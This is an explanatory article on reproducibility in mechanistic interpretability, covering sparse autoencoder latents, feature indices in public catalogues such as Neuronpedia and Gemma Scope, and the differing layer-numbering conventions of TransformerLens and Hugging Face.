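# Reproducibility in Mechanistic Interpretability: Feature Indices, Layer Numbers and Overlap Percentages

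## What an interpretability finding reports

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its behavior. Developers design the training process but don't write the mechanisms it produces, so researchers have to recover them afterwards. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this task to turning a compiled program back into human-readable source code. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides it into three steps: breaking the network into parts, forming a hypothesis about what each part does, and testing the hypothesis.

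Many findings in mechanistic interpretability are numerical. A paper might report that unit 3450 of some collection responds to Arabic, or that two collections share 30% of their contents. Such a finding is reproducible if someone else who starts from the paper arrives at the same unit or percentage. How that can fail depends on what the numbers refer to, and therefore on how a language model is built.

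### Tokens, blocks and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Most current models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and pass it through a stack of blocks. Each block contains an attention layer, which moves information between token positions, followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately.

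Each layer computes something from the vector it receives and adds the result to that vector. The running total at each token position is the residual stream, which Elhage and colleagues describe as the sum of the original token vector and the output of every layer so far. After the last block, the model converts this total into a score for each possible next token.

Because the residual stream changes from block to block, anyone who reports a finding about it has to state the hook point, which is the exact place in the computation where they read or changed the activations (the numbers a network computes on a particular input). For example, the hook point could be the residual stream before or after block 12. They also have to state a direction, since the individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special status. Rotating the whole space would not change the model's behavior if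 every matrix that reads from it or writes to it were rotated to match.

### Neurons

Inside an MLP, the network applies a nonlinear function to the value of each hidden unit, or neuron, separately. This makes neurons natural candidates for parts with separate functions, but many turned out to be hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In an older image model, one neuron responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call neurons that respond to unrelated inputs polysemantic.

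The usual explanation is superposition. A model may represent more features, meaning concepts or patterns, than it has neurons. If each feature is rare, the model can represent it as its own combination of neurons with little interference. On this view, the meaningful unit is a direction in activation space, and each neuron contributes to many directions.

That explanation is now in dispute. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) estimated that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is one sign (positive or negative) of a neuron's activation. Cammarata calls the estimate a working hypothesis and notes that it depends on the threshold for what counts as one thing. Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026) examined what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what makes them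 fire, and found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases.

In a reply titled *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep per token for its prediction error to rise by no more than 2.9%. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had measured that rise in a single model in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, but the number kept rose about twentyfold. Whether larger models look simpler therefore depends on whether one reports the share or the count.

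Neurons have the practical advantage that their numbering comes with the model's weights, so two people who download the same model have the same neuron 2760 in the same layer. Most current interpretability tools instead rely on learned features, whose numbering comes from a second network.

### Sparse autoencoders

The second network is usually a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Researchers record a model's activations at one hook point over a large body of text, then train the SAE to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, called the dictionary. Each numbered unit in the SAE is called a latent and has two vectors. The encoder vector determines how strongly the latent responds to an activation, and the decoder vector is the direction the latent adds to the sum.

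Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give a general form. In slightly simpler notation it is:

z = σ(Eh + e)

ĥ = Dz + d

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α R(z)

Here h is the model's activation vector, z is the list of latent activations and ĥ is the reconstruction. E and D hold the encoder and decoder vectors, and e and d are constant offsets (biases). The function σ sets most of the latent activations to zero. In early SAEs it is ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. The first term of the loss penalises reconstruction error. The second penalises latent activity, usually through the sum of the activations (the L1 penalty), and α sets the weight of this penalty relative to the reconstruction error. A TopK SAE does not need the penalty because it keeps only the k largest activations on each token.

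As a toy example of the arithmetic, suppose the activations have three dimensions, the SAE has five latents, and h = (1.2, 1.6, 0.6) on some token. All biases are zero except the encoder bias of latent 3, which is −0.1.

| Latent | Encoder vector | Encoder output | After ReLU | Decoder vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −1, 0) | −0.4 | 0 | (1, 0, 0) |
| 2 | (−2, 1, 0) | −0.8 | 0 | (0, 1, 0) |
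| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | (0, 0, 1) |
| 4 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 2.0 | 2.0 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) |
| 5 | (−0.6, 0, 0.8) | −0.24 | 0 | (−0.6, 0, 0.8) |

Two latents are active. The SAE's L0 is the average of this count over many tokens. The reconstruction is 0.5 × (0, 0, 1) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (1.2, 1.6, 0.5). Its third coordinate is off by 0.1, which gives a squared error of 0.01. With α = 0.02, the L1 penalty is 0.02 × 2.5 = 0.05, so the loss is 0.06.

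A different encoder could have rebuilt h perfectly from latents 1, 2 and 3, with activations of 1.2, 1.6 and 0.6. The error would be zero, but the penalty would be 0.02 × 3.4 = 0.068, so the total loss would be higher. Training therefore pushes the SAE towards the slightly inaccurate reconstruction that uses fewer latents.

The loss does not depend on the order of the latents. Swapping rows 1 and 4 of the table would change those latents' index numbers but not the SAE's reconstructions. The loss also does not guarantee that a second training run will end with the same five directions, and real dictionaries do differ from run to run. Real dictionaries are also far larger than this one. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors from an MLP layer of 512 neurons.

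### Labels and circuits

A latent comes out of training with a number and two vectors but no name. To find out what it responds to, researchers collect texts on which it is active and look for what they have in common. Researchers used to read the texts themselves, but now a language model often does it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) gave 40 examples for each latent, sampled from the whole range of its activations, to Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and asked it for a succinct explanation. For one latent, the explanation began "Adverbs that express frequency".

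They then tested each label by giving it to the same language model with 100 texts that activate the latent and 100 that do not, and asking which were which. The adverb label scored 0.94 and the average label scored 0.72, while guessing would score about 0.5. Both the label and its score depend on which texts were sampled.

Paulo and Belrose reserve "latent" for the unit in the SAE and "feature" for the concept it may represent. Many papers, including the one by Bricken and colleagues, call the latents themselves features. The distinction helps when comparing SAEs, because two SAEs can share a feature even though each has its own latents.

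A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers propose as the mechanism of one behaviour. Anthropic (2025) describes features as building blocks and circuits as the processes by which they interact, but the components can also be neurons or attention heads (the units that make up an attention layer). The best-known circuit needs two heads, the first of which attends to the previous token. The second, called the induction head, uses the first head's output to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it.

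Papers report circuits as lists of positions, such as (L3, H1) and (L4, H2) for two heads in layers 3 and 4. Trott (2025) points out in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* that a head's position within its layer is arbitrary. Even if the same architecture is trained again on the same data, there is no reason to expect head 1 of layer 3 to do the same job.

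### Addresses, labels and percentages

An interpretability finding usually includes an address, a label and a percentage. Bricken and colleagues reported all three for one latent. They trained two one-layer transformers, A and B, with the same data and settings but different seeds for the initial weights, then trained SAEs on each.

The address A/1/3450 refers to latent 3450 in dictionary-learning run 1 on transformer A. Transformer A has only one layer, so the address needs no layer number. Addresses in deeper models do need one, and Shone and Dunlap write "L28 n2760" for neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The last number is the index, which for a latent has meaning only within one particular dictionary.

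The label for latent A/1/3450 is "Arabic script". A reader could accept the address but dispute the label, because the latent often doesn't fire on the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article. A different latent, A/1/3134, fires there instead. When an Arabic character takes up two tokens, A/1/3450 typically fires only on the second.

Of the tokens on which the latent A/1/3450 is active, 81% are in Arabic script, more than 600 times the script's 0.13% share of the training tokens. But the figure depends on what counts as active. It is 25% where the latent is barely active and 98% where its activation is above 5. All three percentages are correct, but readers can't tell which activations a percentage covers unless the paper gives the cut-off.

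Other percentages describe the overlap between whole dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose report that two SAEs trained on part of Llama 3 8B from different random initial weights shared 30% of their features. That number needs even more explanation than the 81%, because it depends on the rule for deciding when latents from two dictionaries count as the same feature.

### Reproduction, replication and robustness

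Scientists use "reproducible" and "replicable" in contradictory ways. According to The Turing Way, a handbook on reproducible research, the Association for Computing Machinery introduced a definition in 2013 that swapped the meanings computational scientists had used since 1992. The older usage is still more common across disciplines, and the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) follows it.

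In that usage, reproduction means running the same code on the same data, which should often give almost exactly the same digits. Replication means asking the same question with new data. In interpretability, it makes sense to count a new training run as replication too, because a retrained model or SAE is a new object of study even if its training text is unchanged. The Center for Open Science's *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* defines robustness as asking the same question of the same data with a justifiable alternative analysis.

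Reproducing the 81% would mean running the original code on the same tokens with dictionary A/1. Bricken and colleagues partly replicated the finding by searching dictionary B/1, from the other transformer, for the latent whose activity best matched that of A/1/3450 over about 41 million tokens. The best match, with a correlation of 0.91, also responds to Arabic script but has a different index, B/1/1334. A robustness test would keep the tokens and the dictionary but change a choice such as the rule for recognising Arabic script or the minimum activation, which, as noted, can change the result considerably.

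A result can pass one of these tests and fail another. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes a well-known case from neuroscience in which research groups analysed the same dataset to answer the same question and got different results. Each group could presumably have rerun its own code and got the same answer again, so the results were reproducible in that narrow sense but not robust.

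### Uses that depend on the right unit

Errors of this kind matter more because researchers later rely on the specific units reported in papers. In steering, researchers set a unit's activation by hand to change what a model writes. Bricken and colleagues prompted transformer A with the numbers 1 to 10, held A/1/3450 at its highest observed value, and found that the output changed in a way that fitted the label. Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained an SAE on the much larger Llama-3-8B, labelled its features automatically, and used those features to steer the model.

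In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tried using neurons to monitor a model while it runs and to audit it for behaviour that its ordinary outputs may not reveal. The neurons they selected generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in finetuned models.

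In all of these uses, a wrong layer number or feature index can go unnoticed. The residual stream vector has the same length at every block, so software that reads it one block too early runs without an error and returns plausible numbers from the wrong place. An unstable percentage causes harm more slowly. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) notes that people increasingly propose these methods for safety auditing and regulatory compliance, and warns that relying on a single unstable estimate can lead to unjustified confidence in a model's safety.

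## What a feature index identifies in a public catalogue

Researchers often publish the SAEs they train, and some of these appear in feature catalogues, where each latent has a page with its index, example texts and automatic labels. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts many such catalogues, calls latents features, as do most of the releases described here. A paper might cite a feature by a short address such as "feature 9516 at layer 1". To check the finding, a reader has to trace that address to one encoder vector and one decoder vector.

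### One address, field by field

Feature 9516 belongs to a set of SAEs that Joseph Bloom released for GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. Its page has these fields:

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT2-Small | The model whose activations the SAE reads |
| Source set | res-jb | Bloom's residual stream SAEs, one per layer |
| Source | 1-res-jb | The dictionary for layer 1 |
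| Index | 9516 | One of that dictionary's 24,576 latents |
| Configuration path | jbloom/GPT2-Small-SAEs-Reformatted/blocks.1.hook_resid_pre | Where to find the weights |
| Hook point | blocks.1.hook_resid_pre | The residual stream before block 1 |
| Dataset | Skylion007/openwebtext | The collection of text |
| Context size | 128 | Tokens per passage |

The short address omits the model, the release and the hook point, which here is before the block. The model, source and index are enough to find the page, but loading the vectors also requires the configuration path.

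The rest of the page shows results, some of which depend on a sample of text. Neuronpedia lists 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each for this dashboard, or about 3.1 million tokens. The number of prompts equals the number of latents, so the two are easy to confuse. The feature's density, the share of tokens on which it is active, is given as 0.005%. If that figure comes from the same prompts, the feature was active on roughly 160 tokens. Different text could give a different density and different examples.

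The page also lists the output tokens that the feature promotes most, with " layers" at the top. This list is computed from the weights of the model and the SAE, so anyone who has both should get the same list. The labels can vary with the model that writes them. GPT-3.5 Turbo described the feature as "different layers of objects or concepts", and GPT-4o mini as "concepts related to 'layers.'" These two labels are close in meaning, but a label can't replace the index because its wording isn't fixed.

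### Why an index needs its dictionary

Swapping two latents in the toy SAE of the previous section changed their numbers and nothing else. The same holds for any reordering of any ordinary SAE. In the notation used there, z = σ(Eh + e) and ĥ = Dz + d, where row i of E is the encoder vector of latent i and column i of D is its decoder vector. Let P be a permutation matrix, which reorders the entries of a list without altering them. Reordering the latents means replacing the weights with

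E′ = PE,  e′ = Pe,  D′ = DPᵀ

The function σ treats every latent by the same rule, so reordering its inputs just reorders its outputs, and z′ = Pz. (In a JumpReLU SAE, each latent has its own threshold below which its activation becomes zero. The thresholds have to move with their latents.) Since PᵀP is the identity matrix, the new reconstruction is

ĥ′ = DPᵀPz + d = Dz + d = ĥ

Reordering the latents also leaves the number of active latents and the sum of their activations unchanged, so the loss is the same for every order. A dictionary of 16,384 latents has 16,384! equivalent orderings, a number with about 62,000 digits. The order that training produces depends on its random starting point. For example, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes SAEs whose decoder vectors started out random.

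A feature index is a row number in one saved file, and it identifies a latent only within that file. If someone uploaded the same SAE with its latents in a different order, its reconstructions would still be correct, but labels stored under the old indices would be attached to the wrong latents.

It is therefore worth recording which version of the file was used. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026) studied two language models with published SAEs, loaded through the SAELens library. The paper records the repository revision for one set of SAEs but not for the other. The loader does not accept a revision number, so anyone who reruns the code will get whatever version is in the repository at the time.

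Access to a hosted tool can also end. Goodfire offered a public interface to its Llama 3 SAE but deprecated the demo interface and API in February 2026, according to a notice on its *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*. A feature number from a hosted tool is useful only while someone can still obtain the dictionary behind it.

### Gemma Scope and the "canonical" SAE

An address such as "Gemma 2 2B, layer 20, 16k, feature n" is still ambiguous, even though it gives the model, the layer and the width (the number of latents). Google's *Gemma Scope*, a suite of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, includes several SAEs for a given layer and width that differ in L0, the average number of latents active on a token. For example, the SAE at the path layer_20/width_16k/average_l0_71 has an L0 of about 71. Each of these SAEs has its own feature n, and there is no reason to expect those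 features to represent the same thing.

SAELens users can request the "canonical" SAE at a layer and width instead of choosing an L0. This alias refers to the SAE whose average L0 is closest to 100. Google expects only that these SAEs will be "reasonably useful for most tasks". A list in the SAELens repository determines which SAE each alias refers to, and Google links to a snapshot of the list from 22 October 2024. If a paper reports only the alias, readers need the right version of the list to look up the L0.

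Neuronpedia's dictionary names also omit the average L0. The Gemma Scope dictionary for layer 2 is called 2-gemmascope-res-16k, and its average L0 of 141 appears only in the configuration path that Neuronpedia displays. That is twice the L0 of the SAE that Google links to as the Neuronpedia demo for layer 20. Someone who counted active features on the same text in both dictionaries might conclude that layer 2 represents more concepts at once, when much of the difference could come from the sparsity settings.

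Google also warns that the repository has small labelling issues and that some SAEs appear in it twice. Comparing two duplicates would give a perfect overlap regardless of how stable the features are.

Other people have published dictionaries for the same layer. One that David Chanin released for layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B has 32,768 latents, according to Neuronpedia. A feature with index 20,000 could come from Chanin's dictionary but not from a 16k one, while index 9,000 exists in both.

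### Gemma Scope 2

In 2025, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a larger suite for the Gemma 3 models. The *Gemma Scope* landing page is stored in a file called RENAME, but it records no renamings. It links to ten repositories, one each for the base and instruction-tuned versions of five model sizes. The heading still reads "Gemma Scope", although the text below it introduces Gemma Scope 2.

Addresses in the new Gemma Scope 2 suite express L0 as a word instead of a number. One example in Google's *Gemma Scope 2* model card is layer_12_width_16k_l0_small, from the residual stream SAEs for the instruction-tuned 4B model. In the card, "small" means a target L0 of 10 to 20, "medium" means 30 to 60, and "large" means 60 to 150. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* calls the highest setting "big" and gives its range as 90 to 150.

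An SAE with a target L0 of exactly 60 is both medium and large by the model card's definitions. Haldar and colleagues found such SAEs in the 27B model, where "medium" meant a target of 60 at layers 31, 40 and 53, but 53 at layer 16. On their own prompts, the layer 53 SAE averaged only 43 to 46 active latents, because L0 also depends on the tokens measured. Researchers can copy the exact target from the configuration file that accompanies each SAE.

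Widths also have two sets of names. The technical paper and model card use 64k and 256k, while the announcement uses 65k and 262k, presumably for the same widths of 65,536 and 262,144 latents.

The announcement contains an example of an incomplete address. It lists several latents in the form "Layer 53, feature 2878" and attributes them to the instruction-tuned 27B model, but a later sentence attributes them to the 270M model. They must belong to the 27B model, because layer 15 of the 270M model is already about 85% of the way through, so it has no layer 53. The dictionary is harder to infer. McDougall and colleagues list four widths and three L0 targets for the residual stream at layer 53, and feature 2878 exists in all twelve combinations. Feature 50705, also in the announcement, is too high an index only for the 16k width. Readers have to rely on the sentence that names the wrong model,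 which gives the width as 262k and the L0 as medium.

The instruction-tuned versions are an exception to the rule that indices don't carry over between dictionaries. McDougall and colleagues trained these SAEs by starting from the corresponding base-model SAEs and continuing on chat data, so feature n in the instruction-tuned SAE began as feature n in the base one. Most pairs probably still resemble each other, since the team cites earlier work in which most latents transferred without replacement. A particular pair may still differ, so anyone relying on one should compare its two decoder vectors.

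### When the order of the indices matters

Google DeepMind also trained these SAEs with a version of the Matryoshka loss, named after nested Russian dolls. An ordinary SAE has to reconstruct activations well with all its latents together. A Matryoshka SAE must also do so with only the first m₁ latents, the first m₂, and so on up to the full dictionary. In its basic form, the loss adds up the reconstruction errors of these prefixes:

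loss = ‖h − ĥ(m₁)‖² + ‖h − ĥ(m₂)‖² + … + ‖h − ĥ(M)‖² + sparsity penalty

where ĥ(m) is the reconstruction from the first m latents and M is the size of the dictionary.

The toy SAE from the previous section shows why order now matters. Suppose the first three of its five latents form a prefix. On the example token, only latents 3 and 4 were active. The prefix contains latent 3 but not latent 4, so it reconstructs (1.2, 1.6, 0.6) as (0, 0, 0.5), with a squared error of 4.01. Swapping latents 1 and 4 brings the missing direction into the prefix and reduces the error to 0.01. The reconstruction from all five latents is the same either way.

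Training should therefore put broadly useful latents at low indices and specialised ones at high indices. But this argument applies only to swaps across a prefix boundary, because swapping two latents that lie between the same boundaries doesn't change the loss. A low index in a Matryoshka SAE may suggest that a feature is general, but it doesn't identify the feature any better than an index in a standard SAE does.

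Haldar and colleagues looked for this ordering in November 2026. They had Gemma 3 27B rate 1,600 news summaries on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, and recorded which features of a 16k Gemma Scope 2 dictionary were active for each criterion. They then split the dictionary into five equal ranges of indices and computed the Jaccard index for each pair of criteria within each range. If low-index features are more general, different criteria should share more of them. For comparison, they repeated the analysis with Qwen 3.5 27B and an SAE trained without the Matryoshka loss.

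For Gemma, the average overlap was highest in the first index range, as predicted, but fell to its lowest in the second, then rose and fell again. For Qwen, the average overlap tended to increase with the index. Haldar and colleagues concluded that these trends offer little evidence for the Matryoshka hypothesis.

The test had little chance of giving a clear answer. With five ranges, only an unbroken rise or fall would have been statistically significant at the 5% level, because even one swap between neighbouring ranges gives a two-sided p-value of 0.083. Only 132 to 152 features were active for each Gemma criterion, or fewer than 31 per range on average. The release also does not include the prefix boundaries, so a single range may mix several levels. The overlaps compare criteria within one dictionary, so they are not evidence about whether two dictionaries share features.

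### What the size of a catalogue means

Catalogues often come with a count of their features. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026) presents two catalogues for models that process gene activity in single cells instead of text. The catalogue for one of these models, Geneformer, has 82,525 "alive" features, of which 52.4% have a biological annotation. Both numbers depend on a few choices.

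Geneformer has 18 layers and a residual stream of 1,152 dimensions. Kendiukhov trained a separate TopK SAE for each layer, with four latents per dimension, which gives 4,608 latents per layer and 82,944 in total. All but 419 were alive, meaning they were active at least once on 100,000 held-out token positions. Extending the sample could only have raised the count of 82,525 alive latents, since rare ones would have had more chances to appear. That count still depends almost entirely on the chosen width, and eight latents per dimension would have allowed up to 165,888.

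To annotate each latent, Kendiukhov took the 20 genes that activated it most strongly and tested whether they were over-represented in any category of five biological databases. A latent counted as annotated if at least one category passed the test at a false discovery rate of 5%. This was true of 43,241 latents, between 45.4% and 58.6% of those in each layer. More databases or a looser threshold would raise the share without any change to the SAEs.

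The catalogue for the second model, scGPT, has 24,527 alive features, and 31.0% of them have annotations, compared with 52.4% for Geneformer. Kendiukhov suggests that the lower rate may reflect how scGPT encodes gene activity. But the Geneformer SAEs were trained on a single cell line, K562, and the scGPT SAEs on immune, kidney and lung cells, so we can't attribute the gap to the models alone.

Both totals are sums over separate dictionaries, so an index from these catalogues identifies a feature only when given with a model and a layer. F2035 at layer 11 of Geneformer relates to cell differentiation, but every other Geneformer dictionary and every scGPT dictionary also has a latent 2035, so 30 latents share that number.

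Kendiukhov concludes that Geneformer represents at least 82,525 biological concepts in 1,152 dimensions, a compression of more than 70 to 1. This does not follow, because Kendiukhov divides the total number of latents across 18 layers by the dimensions of only one. Within a layer, the ratio is at most 4 to 1, which Kendiukhov chose before training. It is also unclear whether the latents all represent different concepts. Only 2–3% of them match a latent in the adjacent layer by decoder direction, which supports counting them separately. But Kendiukhov also describes the biological content as rebuilt at every layer, and if it is, one concept could have a latent in many of the layers' dictionaries, each with a different decoder direction.

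A catalogue can also be incomplete. When Haldar and colleagues looked up 140 Gemma features on Neuronpedia, 27 had no label. For Qwen 3.5, the site had only the layer 31 dictionary, but their main results came from layer 53.

### Neurons have one numbering per model

The permutation argument applies to neurons too. Shuffling the neurons of an MLP layer, along with the weights into and out of each one, leaves the model's outputs unchanged. But a released model comes with one set of weights in one order, while any number of people can train SAEs on it. A neuron's direction also doesn't depend on a second network. As Shone and Dunlap explain, the neuron adds its activation times a fixed vector to the residual stream, and that vector is a column of the model's own weights.

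Neuron numbers can also remain valid after further training. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron of a finetuned model with the same-numbered neuron in the base model, which is straightforward because finetuning starts from the base model's weights. Features in a newly trained SAE can't be matched to those of another SAE by index in this way.

Recent arguments for returning to neurons are mostly made for other reasons. Cammarata argues that a network's own mechanisms are its legible building blocks, and that researchers who train a dictionary end up studying an approximation of the network instead. Part of the evidence comes from InceptionV1, an older image model. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after changes to the architecture that kept the size and training data the same. For language models, Tigges and colleagues wrote descriptions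 of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B that let another model predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage. This is encouraging, but the comparison was with random text, which is probably easier to rule out than text on a related topic.

If these results hold up, researchers could report many findings in terms of neurons, which can be identified without specifying a dictionary, L0 or configuration path. Otherwise, neurons will still be easy to locate but harder to describe.

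Even neuron addresses can be incomplete. In a mixture-of-experts model such as Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, much of each MLP is divided into separate networks called experts, so the address of a neuron in one of them has to include the expert as well as the layer. The sign of the activation can matter too. Neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct helps the model produce "John", whether the prompt is about the password cracker John the Ripper or about who wrote one of the Gospels. Shone and Dunlap found that it does so through negative activations, which add a negative multiple of its output vector to the residual stream. A reader who steered with a positive activation would push the model away from "John".

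## How layers are numbered, and the errors that follow

The address of a latent or neuron includes a layer number, but "layer 2" can refer to several different vectors. People count blocks from either 0 or 1, and they may mean the vector that enters a block or the one that leaves it.

### One model, several numberings

Two widely used libraries have different conventions. TransformerLens, an interpretability library, counts blocks from 0 and names each place in the computation. In TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure*, `hook_resid_pre` is the residual stream entering a block and `hook_resid_post` is the one leaving it. The preferred names in version 3 are `hook_in` and `hook_out`.

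Hugging Face's Transformers library returns a list called hidden_states. According to Hugging Face's *Model outputs*, this list contains the embedding (the initial token vectors) followed by the output of each block, so a 12-block model returns 13 entries. Entry 0 is the embedding, and entry i is the output of the i-th block.

The last entry is usually an exception because the model has already applied its final normalisation to it. This normalisation rescales the residual stream before the unembedding matrix converts it into logits (one score for each possible next token).

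For GPT-2 Small, which has 12 blocks, the conventions line up as follows:

| Residual stream | Counting from 0 | Counting from 1 | TransformerLens name | Entry of hidden_states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any block | Input to block 0 | Input to block 1 | blocks.0.hook_resid_pre | 0 |
| After one block | Output of block 0 | Output of block 1 | blocks.0.hook_resid_post or blocks.1.hook_resid_pre | 1 |
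| After two blocks | Output of block 1 | Output of block 2 | blocks.1.hook_resid_post or blocks.2.hook_resid_pre | 2 |
| After three blocks | Output of block 2 | Output of block 3 | blocks.2.hook_resid_post or blocks.3.hook_resid_pre | 3 |
| After eleven blocks | Output of block 10 | Output of block 11 | blocks.10.hook_resid_post or blocks.11.hook_resid_pre | 11 |
| After twelve blocks | Output of block 11 | Output of block 12 | blocks.11.hook_resid_post | Usually none |
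| After the final normalisation | – | – | Output of ln_final | Usually 12 |

The last two rows include the word "usually" because the last entry of hidden_states does not always match a separate output called last_hidden_state. Hugging Face warns that some models normalise or otherwise process the last state when they return it. A GPT-2 user asked on the company's forum, in the thread *Last layer hidden state*, whether the last entry came before or after the final normalisation. The general documentation doesn't specify this for individual models, so researchers have to read a model's source code or run a test.

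Negative layer numbers can also cause errors, because −1 means different things in different tools. In hidden_states, entry −1 is the last one. In the older TransformerLens loader, the stop_at_layer setting ends a run before the block it names, so 1 runs only the first block and −1 stops before the last block (TransformerLens, 2025). The "−1" vector from hidden_states has therefore passed through one more block, and usually a normalisation, than the one from TransformerLens.

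### "Layer 1" and "layer 2" in two catalogues

Neuronpedia lists the hook point for feature 9516, from layer 1 of the res-jb catalogue, as blocks.1.hook_resid_pre. This is the input to block 1, which is the output of block 0, so the vector has passed through one block.

Neuronpedia gives the hook name `blocks.2.hook_resid_post` for layer 2 of the Gemma Scope catalogue. This is the output of block 2, so the vector has passed through three blocks (0, 1 and 2). The number of completed blocks therefore differs by two, although the layer numbers differ by one.

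Layer n of res-jb corresponds to entry n of hidden_states, but layer n of Gemma Scope corresponds to entry n + 1. Using the res-jb rule on Gemma Scope gives a vector from one block too early. The Gemma Scope rule fails at the model's last block if the last entry is normalised, because the SAE takes the residual stream before normalisation.

### What else changes the vector

Two people who agree on how to count blocks can still extract different vectors. A block has several sites of the same width: its input, the output of its attention layer, the residual stream after attention, the output of its MLP and the block's own output. Researchers train SAEs at more than one of these, so "layer 5" alone doesn't identify the site.

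The TransformerLens documentation lists the name attn.hook_out twice, once for the attention layer's output and once for the residual stream after attention, which also includes everything earlier blocks added. In GPT-2, a block's output is the sum of its input, the attention output and the MLP output, so checking whether the three recorded vectors add up to the block's output would show which meaning applies.

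TransformerLens can also rewrite a model's weights without changing its predictions, and its *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* lists the options. One folds the scale and bias of each normalisation step into the weights that follow it. Another, called centring, subtracts the mean from the weights that write to the residual stream, so that the coordinates of each contribution sum to zero. Centring doesn't change GPT-2's predictions because the model's normalisation steps already subtract the mean, but it does change the residual stream, and therefore the input to an SAE.

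In the toy SAE from the first section, subtracting the mean of about 1.13 turns the input (1.2, 1.6, 0.6) into roughly (0.07, 0.47, −0.53). Latents 2 and 4 are now active, with activations of about 0.33 and 0.41, instead of latents 3 and 4. The number of active latents is still two, so checking L0 would not reveal the problem. With hundreds of dimensions, the mean is only one direction among many, so the effect may be much smaller.

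The library version determines whether this processing happens by default. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) explains that the older loader folded and centred the weights automatically, while the new one leaves Hugging Face's weights as they are. The same hook name in GPT-2 can therefore return different vectors before and after an upgrade. Neuronpedia's page for feature 9516 has no field for weight processing, so readers can't tell from the page which version to use with the SAE.

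Restoring the old hook names can also restore the old weight processing. The TransformerLens migration guide shows hook_resid_pre working on a newly loaded model, but the compatibility mode page says the old names are available only in that mode. A researcher who turns the mode on just to get the names will also fold and centre the weights, unless they set no_processing to True.

Numerical precision usually has a smaller effect, but mixture-of-experts models can amplify it. These models send each token to only a few experts, and a tiny rounding difference can change which ones. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports a standard deviation of around 0.002 in the absolute error rate of the logits for Mixtral, one such model, in tests at half precision.

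The older TransformerLens loader adds a start-of-text token to text input by default, even for models trained without one. The reason, according to the documentation, is that attention heads often attend to the first position when they have nothing else to attend to, and information about the token there is lost. A researcher who passes in a list of token numbers instead of text gets no extra token. The extra token shifts every position by one and can change the activations on all later tokens.

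A chat template, the markup that separates a user's turns from a model's, also adds tokens. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) left out both the template and the start token so that base models and their successors would receive identical input. Tsatsos averaged activations over the last eight tokens of each prompt, and with a template, some of those tokens would probably have been markup. Without it, the chat models ran outside their usual format, which Tsatsos lists as a limitation.

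### Relative depth

Layer 20 is near the end of a 24-block model but only a quarter of the way through an 80-block one. Researchers therefore often compare models of different sizes by relative depth, such as "70% of the way through". They still need a rule for converting that percentage into a specific block in each model.

In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) tested whether hidden states help predict errors beyond what a model's outputs reveal. They fixed the relative depth at 0.7 in advance, which for the 28 blocks of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gives 0.7 × 28 = 19.6. They specify that they used the output of block 19, counting from 0, which is entry 20 of `hidden_states`.

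Without that detail, a reader could have chosen any of three neighbouring entries. Rounding 19.6 down to block 19 gives entry 20, and rounding it up to block 20 gives entry 21. Because the blocks are numbered from 0 to 27, a reader might also calculate 0.7 × 27 = 18.9 and round it down to block 18, which gives entry 19.

Even a worked example may not identify the rule. Li and colleagues' choice for Qwen fits both "round down to a block number" and "round to the nearest entry", but these rules give different results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which they also studied. That model has 32 blocks, and 0.7 × 32 = 22.4. The first rule gives block 22 and therefore entry 23, while the second gives entry 22. Stating the entry for every model is safest.

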